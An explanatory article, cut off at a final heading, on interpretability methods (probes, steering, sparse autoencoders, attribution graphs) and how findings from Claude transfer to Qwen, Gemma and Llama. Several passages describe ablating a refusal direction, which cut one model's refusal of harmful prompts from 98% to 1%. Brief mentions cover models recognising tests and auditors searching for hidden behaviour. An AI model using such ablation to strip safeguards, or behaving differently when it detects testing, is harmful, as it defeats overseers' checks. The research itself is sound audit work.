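# Activation-based interpretability on open-weight models: what carries over from Claude to Qwen, Gemma and Llama

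## Activations, open weights and three meanings of transfer

Activation-based interpretability is the study of a neural network through its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model produces a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Researchers try to work out what information the lists contain and which parts of it affect the model's answer. One practical use is auditing, because activations can contain information that the written output leaves out, such as signs that the model has recognised a conversation as a test.

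Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed or first scaled up several of the best-known interpretability methods. It does not publish Claude's weights, the trained numerical parameters that make up the model. Alibaba, Google DeepMind and Meta publish the weights of Qwen, Gemma and Llama respectively, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. In much recent work, researchers rebuild on these models what Anthropic did on Claude. How much carries over depends partly on what "carrying over" means, and explaining that requires some background on how the models work.

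### From tokens to the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost all current ones are transformers, and interpretability researchers mostly describe transformers in the way that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second part, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after any layer

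vector = embedding + everything that the layers so far have added.

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt gives 3,200 activations, counting one per token after each layer.

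In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind illustrates what such a vector holds with the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the stream comes to contain "the current token is Jordan" and "the previous token is Michael". Together these work like a database key, and MLP layers respond by adding what the model has stored about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the word "sport" appears, and attention later retrieves the part that the sentence needs.

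The individual entries of the vector mostly have no meaning of their own. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust all the matrices to match, which would change the numbers inside the model but not its behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a small transformer after slightly changing its normalisation step. The rotation altered its prediction error by less than a different random seed would. Training does not treat all coordinates exactly alike. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which they tentatively attributed to the optimizer. But nothing makes the 700th number in a Qwen vector correspond to the 700th number in a Llama vector.

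### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates mean little, the natural place to look for a concept is a direction, which is a combination of all the coordinates. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "queen" lay close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed "male to female" vector. Its general form is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on it. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, has many supporting examples but is hard to refute, so it is more a working assumption than a hypothesis.

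A toy model whose residual stream has only three numbers is enough to show how researchers find a direction and what they do with it. Suppose someone runs it on a batch of true statements and a batch of false ones and averages the activations at the last token of each. The true statements average (3, 2, 1) and the false ones (1, 1, 3). The difference of the two means,

t = (3, 2, 1) − (1, 1, 3) = (2, 1, −2),

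is a candidate "truth" direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. Here it multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of t and adds up the products. The activation (4, 3, 1) scores 8 + 3 − 2 = 9, and (1, 2, 3) scores 2 + 2 − 6 = −2. The midpoint between the two means scores 1.5. With 1.5 as the threshold, the probe labels the first statement true and the second false.

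Steering changes the activation while the model is running. Adding t to (1, 2, 3) gives (3, 3, 1), which scores 7, and the later layers use this new activation as if the statement had looked true. The opposite operation, ablation, subtracts however much of the direction an activation contains. (4, 3, 1) contains exactly one copy of t, so ablation leaves (2, 2, 3), which scores 0. Real experiments use the same arithmetic with thousands of coordinates.

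A successful probe shows that the information is present and that a linear rule can extract it. To show that the model uses the information, one has to intervene and see whether the output changes. A failed probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher may have picked the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% accuracy, which showed that the model represented the board linearly, but probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62% to 75%.

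### What weight access permits

Someone who uses a model through an API sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the output tokens. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and record the activation at any layer and token, which is necessary for training a probe. They can also intervene by changing an activation partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered value. A backward pass through the network gives them gradients, which measure how a tiny change in any activation would affect any later quantity. The Jacobian lens, a readout of the words that an activation disposes the model to say, uses these gradients, so fitting one requires the weights, the activations and a backward pass, as the explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out. Someone with the weights can also copy the model and train the copy further.

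*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access includes activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to the leading closed models, at the developer's discretion. Everyone has white-box access to an open-weight model from the day of its release. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability platform, hosts tools for inspecting and steering dozens of models in a browser, including models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

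However, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compared auditors with different amounts of all three and found that more access improved their performance only marginally. The highest level of access it tested included internal representations but not weights or training data, so it doesn't show how much full access would help.

Many methods were first used on closed models, even though open models are much easier to study. A company about to release a frontier model has full access to it, a pressing reason to examine it, and the computing power to do so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes a method that requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and few outside groups could have developed it at the same scale. Anthropic now uses the method in its pre-release audits, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and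 Claude Mythos Preview. But researchers had found interpretable features in the small open model Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries that break an activation into a few features) before Anthropic scaled the technique up to Claude 3 Sonnet.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot repeat its experiments on that model, however much else it publishes. For the Jacobian lens, Anthropic released its code and many of its test prompts, but not Claude's weights or the text it used to fit Claude's lenses. Nanda had an advance draft and an invitation from Anthropic to review the work, but he still ran his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. When a result on Qwen differs from the one on Claude, the cause may be the model, the data or an error in the reimplementation, and nobody outside Anthropic can run further tests on Claude's activations to find out which.

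### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" and "generalise" for at least three different achievements.

With **a retrained method**, a team runs the same training procedure again on a new model. One example is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models, one trained to turn an activation into a text description and the other to turn the description back into the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) evaluated the method on three Claude models and also released trained versions for several open models. Both models in the pair start as copies of the model under study and learn from its activations, so the open versions share a training procedure with the Claude versions but no trained weights.

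One meaning of transfer is **a replicated finding**, where a result reported in one model turns up in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to argue that Claude keeps the intermediate steps of its reasoning in a kind of working memory, which can be read and altered. Nanda reports that the core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, though some held more weakly. For example, swapping one concept for another changed what Qwen reported about its own state, but the effect was small.

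A **carried-over tool** is a direction, a probe or an explainer built on one model and applied to another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the direction that represents refusal in one model, translated it into a second model's coordinates with a linear map, and added it there to make the second model refuse harmless prompts. Across 100 pairs of open models, the translated direction had on average 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, and 102% when the fitting data also included 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts.

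Success in one of these senses is weaker evidence of success in the others than one might expect. A method can run on a new model without reproducing the original finding. Nanda's lens worked on Qwen, but the Claude results on planning rhymes in poetry and on multi-step arithmetic did not replicate. He suggests that experimenter error or Qwen being the weaker model may explain this, and both are plausible. Armstrong and colleagues found a clearer case when they computed a refusal direction for each of their models using the same method. In most of them, adding the direction at the right strength made the model refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, never got beyond 20%. In Qwen2.5-72B, adding the direction had no effect at the middle layer, where it worked for the others, but produced refusals every time at three quarters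 of the depth. A test of only the middle layer would therefore have looked like a failed replication.

Even when a finding replicates across models, the tools are not interchangeable. Two models may both have a refusal direction, but their vectors can differ in length and their coordinates do not line up, so the direction from one is meaningless in the other without a fitted map between them. The map itself can also fail. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted theirs only on grade-school mathematics problems, the transferred direction recovered 2% of the effect, in models whose own refusal directions worked. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the second model lacks the mechanism.

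A successful transfer shows only that the two models represent the concept in question similarly. Whether transfer succeeds also depends on the tool. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a linear map moved probes and steering vectors between two sizes of model in the same family, but sparse autoencoders did not transfer without additional training.

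### A base model and its own fine-tunes

Transfer is easier between a base model and its instruction-tuned version than in the other cases. Developers first train the base model to predict text, then continue training it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The instruction-tuned or "instruct" model starts from the base model's weights, so its vectors have the same number of coordinates and the further training starts from the same coordinate system. A researcher can copy a direction from one model to the other without a map.

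Whether the direction still works depends on what the later training did to the concept. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using the difference-of-means method described above, and applied them to the activations of the instruct version. On six sets of statements, the probes' accuracy was within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes built on the instruct model itself, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Steering with the base model's truth direction also flipped the instruct model's "true" and "false" answers about as well as steering with the instruct model's own direction. Confidence seems to behave similarly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), directions taken from base models shifted the stated confidence of their instruct versions in all three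 families tested, though more strongly in some than in others.

Refusal directions, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the instruct model in the experiment of Du and colleagues. Adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless prompts, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Without intervention, the instruct model refused 98% of harmful prompts. Ablating its own direction cut that to 1%, but ablating the base model's left it at 95%. This is probably because refusal comes largely from post-training, since the base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts. An intermediate version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, gave mixed results. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but ablating that direction had no effect on its refusal of harmful ones. Transfer from instruct to base is easier,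 and earlier work that Du and colleagues cite had already moved a refusal direction that way.

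## How Qwen, Gemma and Llama models differ inside

Models from different families can differ in depth, width, normalisation, vocabulary and attention mechanism, all of which a base model and its instruct version share. Any of these differences can make an activation-reading method work in one family and fail in another.

The families still have a lot in common. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama's design as a strong influence on later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Anthropic has not published Claude's number of layers, width, normalisation or attention mechanism, so outsiders cannot check whether an architectural difference explains why a result on Qwen differs from the one on Claude.

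### Depth and width

The table lists the main models in the experiments. Width is the number of entries in one activation. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, while mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only some of them. Most of the dimensions come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) and the model page *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

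| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | dense |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | dense |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 | dense |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 | 4,096 | dense |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 40 | 5,120 | dense |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64 | 5,120 | dense |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 40 | 2,048 | MoE |
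| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 48 | 3,072 | MoE |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 26 | 2,304 | dense |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 | dense |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 48 | 3,840 | dense |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | dense |

A direction from one model cannot be used directly in a model of a different width, because it has the wrong number of coordinates. The mistake is easier to miss when the widths match. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B both have 3,584 coordinates, so applying a Qwen direction to Gemma raises no error, even though the coordinates are unrelated.

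Layer numbers do not carry over between models either. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only a quarter of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, so researchers usually match layers by relative depth. The four open natural language autoencoders (NLAs) read layers 20, 32, 41 and 53 of their models (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). All four layers are between 66% and 71% of the way through. Matching by relative depth is only a rule of thumb, as the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B showed.

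### Normalisation

Before an attention or MLP part reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies each by a learned weight. Llama and Qwen normalise only this input:

new vector = old vector + part(RMSNorm(old vector)).

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the output of each part before adding it:

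new vector = old vector + RMSNorm(part(RMSNorm(old vector))).

Where a model applies normalisation may affect how its activations grow with depth. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest activation values in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models keep increasing from layer to layer. In most models with input normalisation only, they stay roughly constant through the middle layers. A steering strength that suits one layer of Gemma may therefore be too weak a few layers later.

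The models also store their learned normalisation weights differently. Gemma multiplies by 1 + w, where w is the stored weight, while Llama multiplies by w. Any readout that passes a middle-layer activation through the final normalisation and the unembedding has to use the formula for that model, so code written for Llama can produce wrong scores on Gemma.

### Vectors of very large norm

In most language models, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, because one or two of their entries are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called these entries massive activations and loosely defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. In Llama-2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The massive entries appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the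 first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-70B, they could exceed 15,000.

In Llama-2-7B, outlier activations appear abruptly when the second layer's MLP writes them into the residual stream. Later layers add only small amounts to the same coordinates, so the outliers persist until a layer near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The outliers start in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5-7B and in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B.

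Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single coordinate. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the vector entering the second layer's MLP was 8.8 at the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed this MLP random numbers, outliers appeared if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. This happens because the MLP computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a gate that leaves large positive values almost unchanged, and multiplies the results. If one input x becomes large, both factors grow in proportion to x, so the output grows with x². In Llama-3.2-1B, the weights attached to coordinate 894 direct almost all of this growth into one fixed output pattern, which matches the pattern of the outliers. Six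 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families have such a coordinate, each at its own fixed position.

The activation at an outlier token contains little information about the text. In the earlier three-number toy model, if one token has the vector (1000, 1, 3) and another has (1000, 3, 1), RMSNorm turns both into approximately (1.73, 0, 0), so the next layer receives almost the same input for each. Models seem to direct attention to these near-constant vectors when there is no useful information to retrieve. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive entries in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged.

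Removing the outliers to clean up activations is therefore unsafe, though the damage depends on the model. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9 to 6,249 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 7 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear indicator of which models would be badly affected.

Studies measure outliers in different ways, so the available figures for the families are only partly comparable:

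- **Largest single entry.** Mao and colleagues report about 400 in Llama-3.2-1B. Owen and colleagues report that entries in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, which they give as the limit of the 16-bit number format float16.
- **Norm at the first position.** Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report a peak of 310 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B, presumably relative to ordinary tokens.
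- **Share of all variance along one direction, at the middle layer.** Delisle and Tan report 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, 78% in Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B.

Gemma 3 has the largest entries in absolute terms, but its outliers stand out less than Llama's, probably because its ordinary activations are also large.

The families also differ in where the outliers occur. Llama 3 models have them at the first position whatever token is there, according to *House of Cards* (2024). In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Owen and colleagues found them only when the input began with the special start-of-text token. The same text can therefore produce very different activations in Gemma 2 depending on whether a researcher includes that token. Many researchers discard the first position, which works well for Llama. Delisle and Tan found that doing so cut the dominant direction's share of the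 variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How outliers disturb a method

Many activation-reading tools learn by minimising squared error, which gives long vectors most of the weight. Suppose a batch contains 999 activations of length 10 and one of length 3,000. The squared lengths of the 999 ordinary activations add up to 99,900, while the outlier's squared length is 9,000,000. A tool that reconstructs only the outlier recovers about 99% of the total squared length while ignoring the other 999 tokens.

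When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, rare, very long activation vectors produced a heavy tail of errors. They first compressed the errors with a logarithm. Their current method scales every activation to the same length before computing the error, so they no longer need the logarithm for the heavy tail.

Scaling discards the length of each vector, but this probably matters little. In an experiment in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. The paper also describes another way length can mislead. Sparse autoencoders and probes score a feature with the same sum of products, so an activation twice as long scores twice as high even if its direction is the same.

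Outliers can also create an apparent difference between families. Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar activations remain across the layers of sixteen models, and compared this with the similarity expected if each layer's addition were unrelated to all the others. Fifteen models, including Llama-3.1-8B and all the Qwen3.5 models, had more similar layers than expected. Gemma-3-12B was the only exception, but it also exceeded the expected similarity once they scaled every token's activation vector to the same length.

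Extreme activation values can also undermine mathematical arguments about a method. In one derivation, the Jacobian lens is roughly the best linear prediction of the model's output from an activation, assuming that activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations have far too many extreme values for that assumption to hold.

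Gemma 3's activations can exceed the range of float16, so a script that runs Llama safely in that format can produce infinite values on Gemma. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision.

### Attention in recent Qwen and Gemma models

In Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the dense Qwen3 models, every layer uses full attention, which lets each token draw on every earlier token. Gemma 2 alternates full layers with local ones, where each token can draw only on a limited window of recent tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for every full one, with a local window of 1,024 tokens. In a long prompt, information from far back can reach a token directly only at a full layer, so a reading taken just before that layer may miss it. Most interpretability experiments use prompts too short for this to matter.

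Qwen3.5 differs more. It repeats a pattern of three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, followed by one layer of full attention, and Qwen3.6 keeps this arrangement. Linear attention updates a fixed-size summary at each token instead of accessing earlier tokens individually, which takes less computation on long texts. These layers have no ordinary table of attention weights, so a method that uses such tables to trace information from token to token needs a different procedure for three quarters of the model's layers.

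The pattern also affects the outliers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that outliers peak just before each full-attention layer and partly persist in between. This held in Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, although the height of the peaks varied. Adjacent layers can thus have quite different outliers, and a method compared across layers might seem to get better and worse every four layers for this reason alone. The peaks matter to the computation. In smaller research models with the same kind of linear attention, deleting the four largest entries before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the unmodified models.

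### Mixture-of-experts models

In an MoE model, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single MLP. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores. Some models add a shared expert that processes every token.

Routing complicates methods that rely on gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which normally leaves the choice of experts the same. A strong steering vector may send the token to different experts, and the gradient doesn't account for that switch. Computing gradients also requires a decision about how to treat the router's scores. For one variant of the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* page describes a backward pass that treats the router as fixed.

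MoE models can also be narrow for their size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a width of 2,048, while the dense Qwen3.5-4B has a width of 2,560. If a researcher sets the number of features in each model's sparse autoencoder to the same multiple of the width, as Delisle and Tan did, the 35B model's autoencoder will have fewer features than the 4B model's.

### Vocabularies, embeddings and chat templates

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have about 152,000, Qwen3.5 has about 250,000 and Gemma 3 has about 262,000. Methods that describe an activation by ranking tokens, such as the Jacobian lens, are limited to the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A concept such as "New Zealand" cannot appear as one entry if the vocabulary has no single token for it.

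Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, and one or two Chinese characters often carry the meaning of a whole English word or phrase. A readout from Qwen may therefore rank a Chinese token highly even when the prompt is in English. Filtering out these tokens may remove the most informative ones.

The models also tokenize numbers differently. Llama 3 can represent "437" as one token, while Qwen and Gemma split it into three digits. A token-ranking method can therefore recover the whole number in Llama 3 but at best the first digit in Qwen and Gemma, which matters when an experiment looks for an intermediate result in arithmetic.

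Some Gemma models, such as Gemma 3n, have extra embedding tables that give each layer a small vector for the current token. Information about the token can then enter at a late layer without passing through the earlier residual stream, so an activation from the middle of the model may lack information that later layers use. The tables also complicate methods that replace a token's embedding with an activation, because later layers still receive the replaced token's vectors.

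The models also differ in their chat templates, the fixed text that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that Gemma 3 has no system role, so its template places the system prompt inside the user's turn. Llama 3.3 inserts a date before the system prompt, and that date can influence every activation after it. With the same short system prompt, they counted 19 token positions in Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3.3 (without the date) and 16 in Gemma 3. A probe that reads a fixed position, such as the tenth token, would read different parts of the conversation in different models. Researchers have to match positions by their role, such as the last token of the user's message, and even then the preceding text is not identical.

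## Feature dictionaries, circuit tracing and single neurons

Unlike the probes and steering vectors described so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a concept first. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

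The dictionary has more entries than the activation has coordinates because of the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost perpendicular to the others. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

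### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, write them as

f(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f(x) lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b.

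Take the toy model with three numbers in its residual stream and the activation (4, 3, 1). Suppose an SAE with four features, zero biases and k = 2 has learned these weights:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Score | After ReLU and TopK | Direction in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (½, ½, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| C | (½, −½, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | (1, −1, 0) |
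| D | (−½, 0, ½) | −1.5 | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) |

The decoder adds 3.5 × (1, 1, 0) and 1 × (0, 0, 1) to get (3.5, 3.5, 1). The loss is the squared error, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Keeping feature C as well would have reproduced the activation exactly, but with three features instead of two.

Earlier SAEs had no TopK step. They added a penalty to the loss instead:

loss = squared error + λ × sum of the feature activations.

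In the example, dropping C adds 0.5 to the error and takes 0.5λ off the penalty, so it lowers the total loss if λ is greater than 1. However, the penalty also shrinks the features that remain. He et al. found that TopK cut the number of active features per token from about 150 to 50 while reconstruction stayed as good or improved. Under TopK, though, a feature can drop out merely because others are stronger, so after training they replaced it with a fixed threshold, a rule known as JumpReLU.

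They judge reconstruction by explained variance and by how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. They define explained variance as 1 minus the squared error divided by the activation's squared length, which in the example is 1 − 0.5/26, or 98%. The second measure is more informative, because a few very long vectors can dominate the explained variance. He and colleagues left the start-of-text token out of their training data, which removes most of Llama's outliers.

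A trained feature has a number but no label, so researchers have to find out what it stands for. They usually collect the passages where it is most active and have a strong language model summarise what those passages share. They also check which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely. To find features for a particular concept, they can compare average feature activations on texts with and without that concept. A label based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones.

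### From Claude to public dictionaries

Anthropic (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer research model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. It then trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. It did not release them, and they would be of little use to outsiders without Claude's weights.

The public suites have smaller dictionaries but cover many more places in the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, mostly with 16,000 to 128,000 features per dictionary and up to a million at some layers. He et al. trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, in two sizes at each of four positions in each of the 32 layers. The table is based on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose Qwen3 dictionaries are in the last row. Some suites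 also include transcoders, a variant of the SAE used to trace computations.

| Suite | Models | Positions | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | the same four | public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | the same four | proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | residual stream | proprietary |
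| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | instruction-tuned Qwen3 | residual stream, attention output, MLP output | public |

Alibaba's own suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers every layer of seven models, five dense and two mixture-of-experts (MoE). All are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is the instruct version. The Qwen team trained two SAEs per layer, 544 in all. In the dense models, the dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. That ratio gives only 32,000 features for the two MoE models, which are narrow, so the team added dictionaries of 128,000 to capture finer distinctions. The team also had to filter out activations with extremely large norms, which were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

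The Qwen team uses the features as development tools. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the features active in the response, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English only. In another case, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Both are single examples, but the team also built a multilingual toxicity classifier from SAE features and used SAE features in fine-tuning to discourage language mixing. Auditors also search SAE features for signs of hidden behaviour, and can now use natural language autoencoders instead.

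### Matching features between models

Each dictionary belongs to one layer of one model, so feature 6159 in a Qwen dictionary is unrelated to feature 6159 in a Gemma dictionary. To find counterparts, researchers can run both models on the same text and look for pairs of features that are active on the same words. Anthropic reported in 2023 that features were largely universal across models, but the models it studied were tiny.

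Matching features between Qwen, Gemma and Llama is harder. In the model-stitching experiments described earlier, SAEs needed additional training even to transfer between two sizes of model in one family. The tokenizers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama also split text differently, so activations don't line up token by token. The public dictionaries differ in training text, sparsity rule and size, and a concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. A feature without a match is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models.

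Researchers can also compare models by checking whether their features play the same roles in a computation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude, a vastly larger model. They also say that a lack of transcoders for similarly capable models hinders comparisons between model families.

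### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. Researchers use transcoders to study that computation. A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace the MLP's thousands of hidden units with a few labelled features. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to all later layers, which works better but takes much more memory.

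The substitution loses some accuracy. In *Gemma Scope*, transcoders on Gemma-2-2B harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did. The paper lists several possible reasons, including Gemma's gated MLPs and an implementation error.

With a transcoder at every layer, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. An arrow between two features shows how much the earlier one directly adds to the later one's score. For example, if feature A from the earlier example is active at 3.5 and writes (1, 1, 0) into the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer has encoder weights (½, 0, ½), then A adds 3.5 × ½ = 1.75 to the later feature's score. This calculation is exact only if attention and normalisation stay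 fixed, so the method uses their values from the original run. Researchers then remove the weak arrows, group similar features, and test the result by changing features and observing the output.

Anthropic used these graphs for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One graph, for example, showed how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 2025, members of the Anthropic Fellows program released circuit-tracer, an open library for the same method. According to Anthropic, the library had already been used before its release to study how Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B reason in several steps and represent different languages. It later added support for Qwen3-4B, and Neuronpedia now hosts circuit tracing for Gemma 3. Since version 0.3.1, circuit-tracer can handle any model in the widely used Transformers format after a short set-up,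 though the user still needs transcoders for that model.

In a joint post from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025), the groups that had rebuilt the method reported that they had reproduced many of the original findings. The behaviours they could study in small models were often less interesting than those in Claude. They also described three limitations:

- **Missing pieces.** Error nodes are often so prevalent that they hide the important parts of the circuit.
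- **One prompt at a time.** A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
- **Broken geometry.** Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show a lookup table, with a feature for each combination of inputs.

The last limitation also affects comparisons between models. Two graphs can look alike because transcoders simplify different mechanisms in the same way, so similar graphs from Gemma and Claude are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when interventions on both models have the same effect.

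### Does Qwen plan its rhymes?

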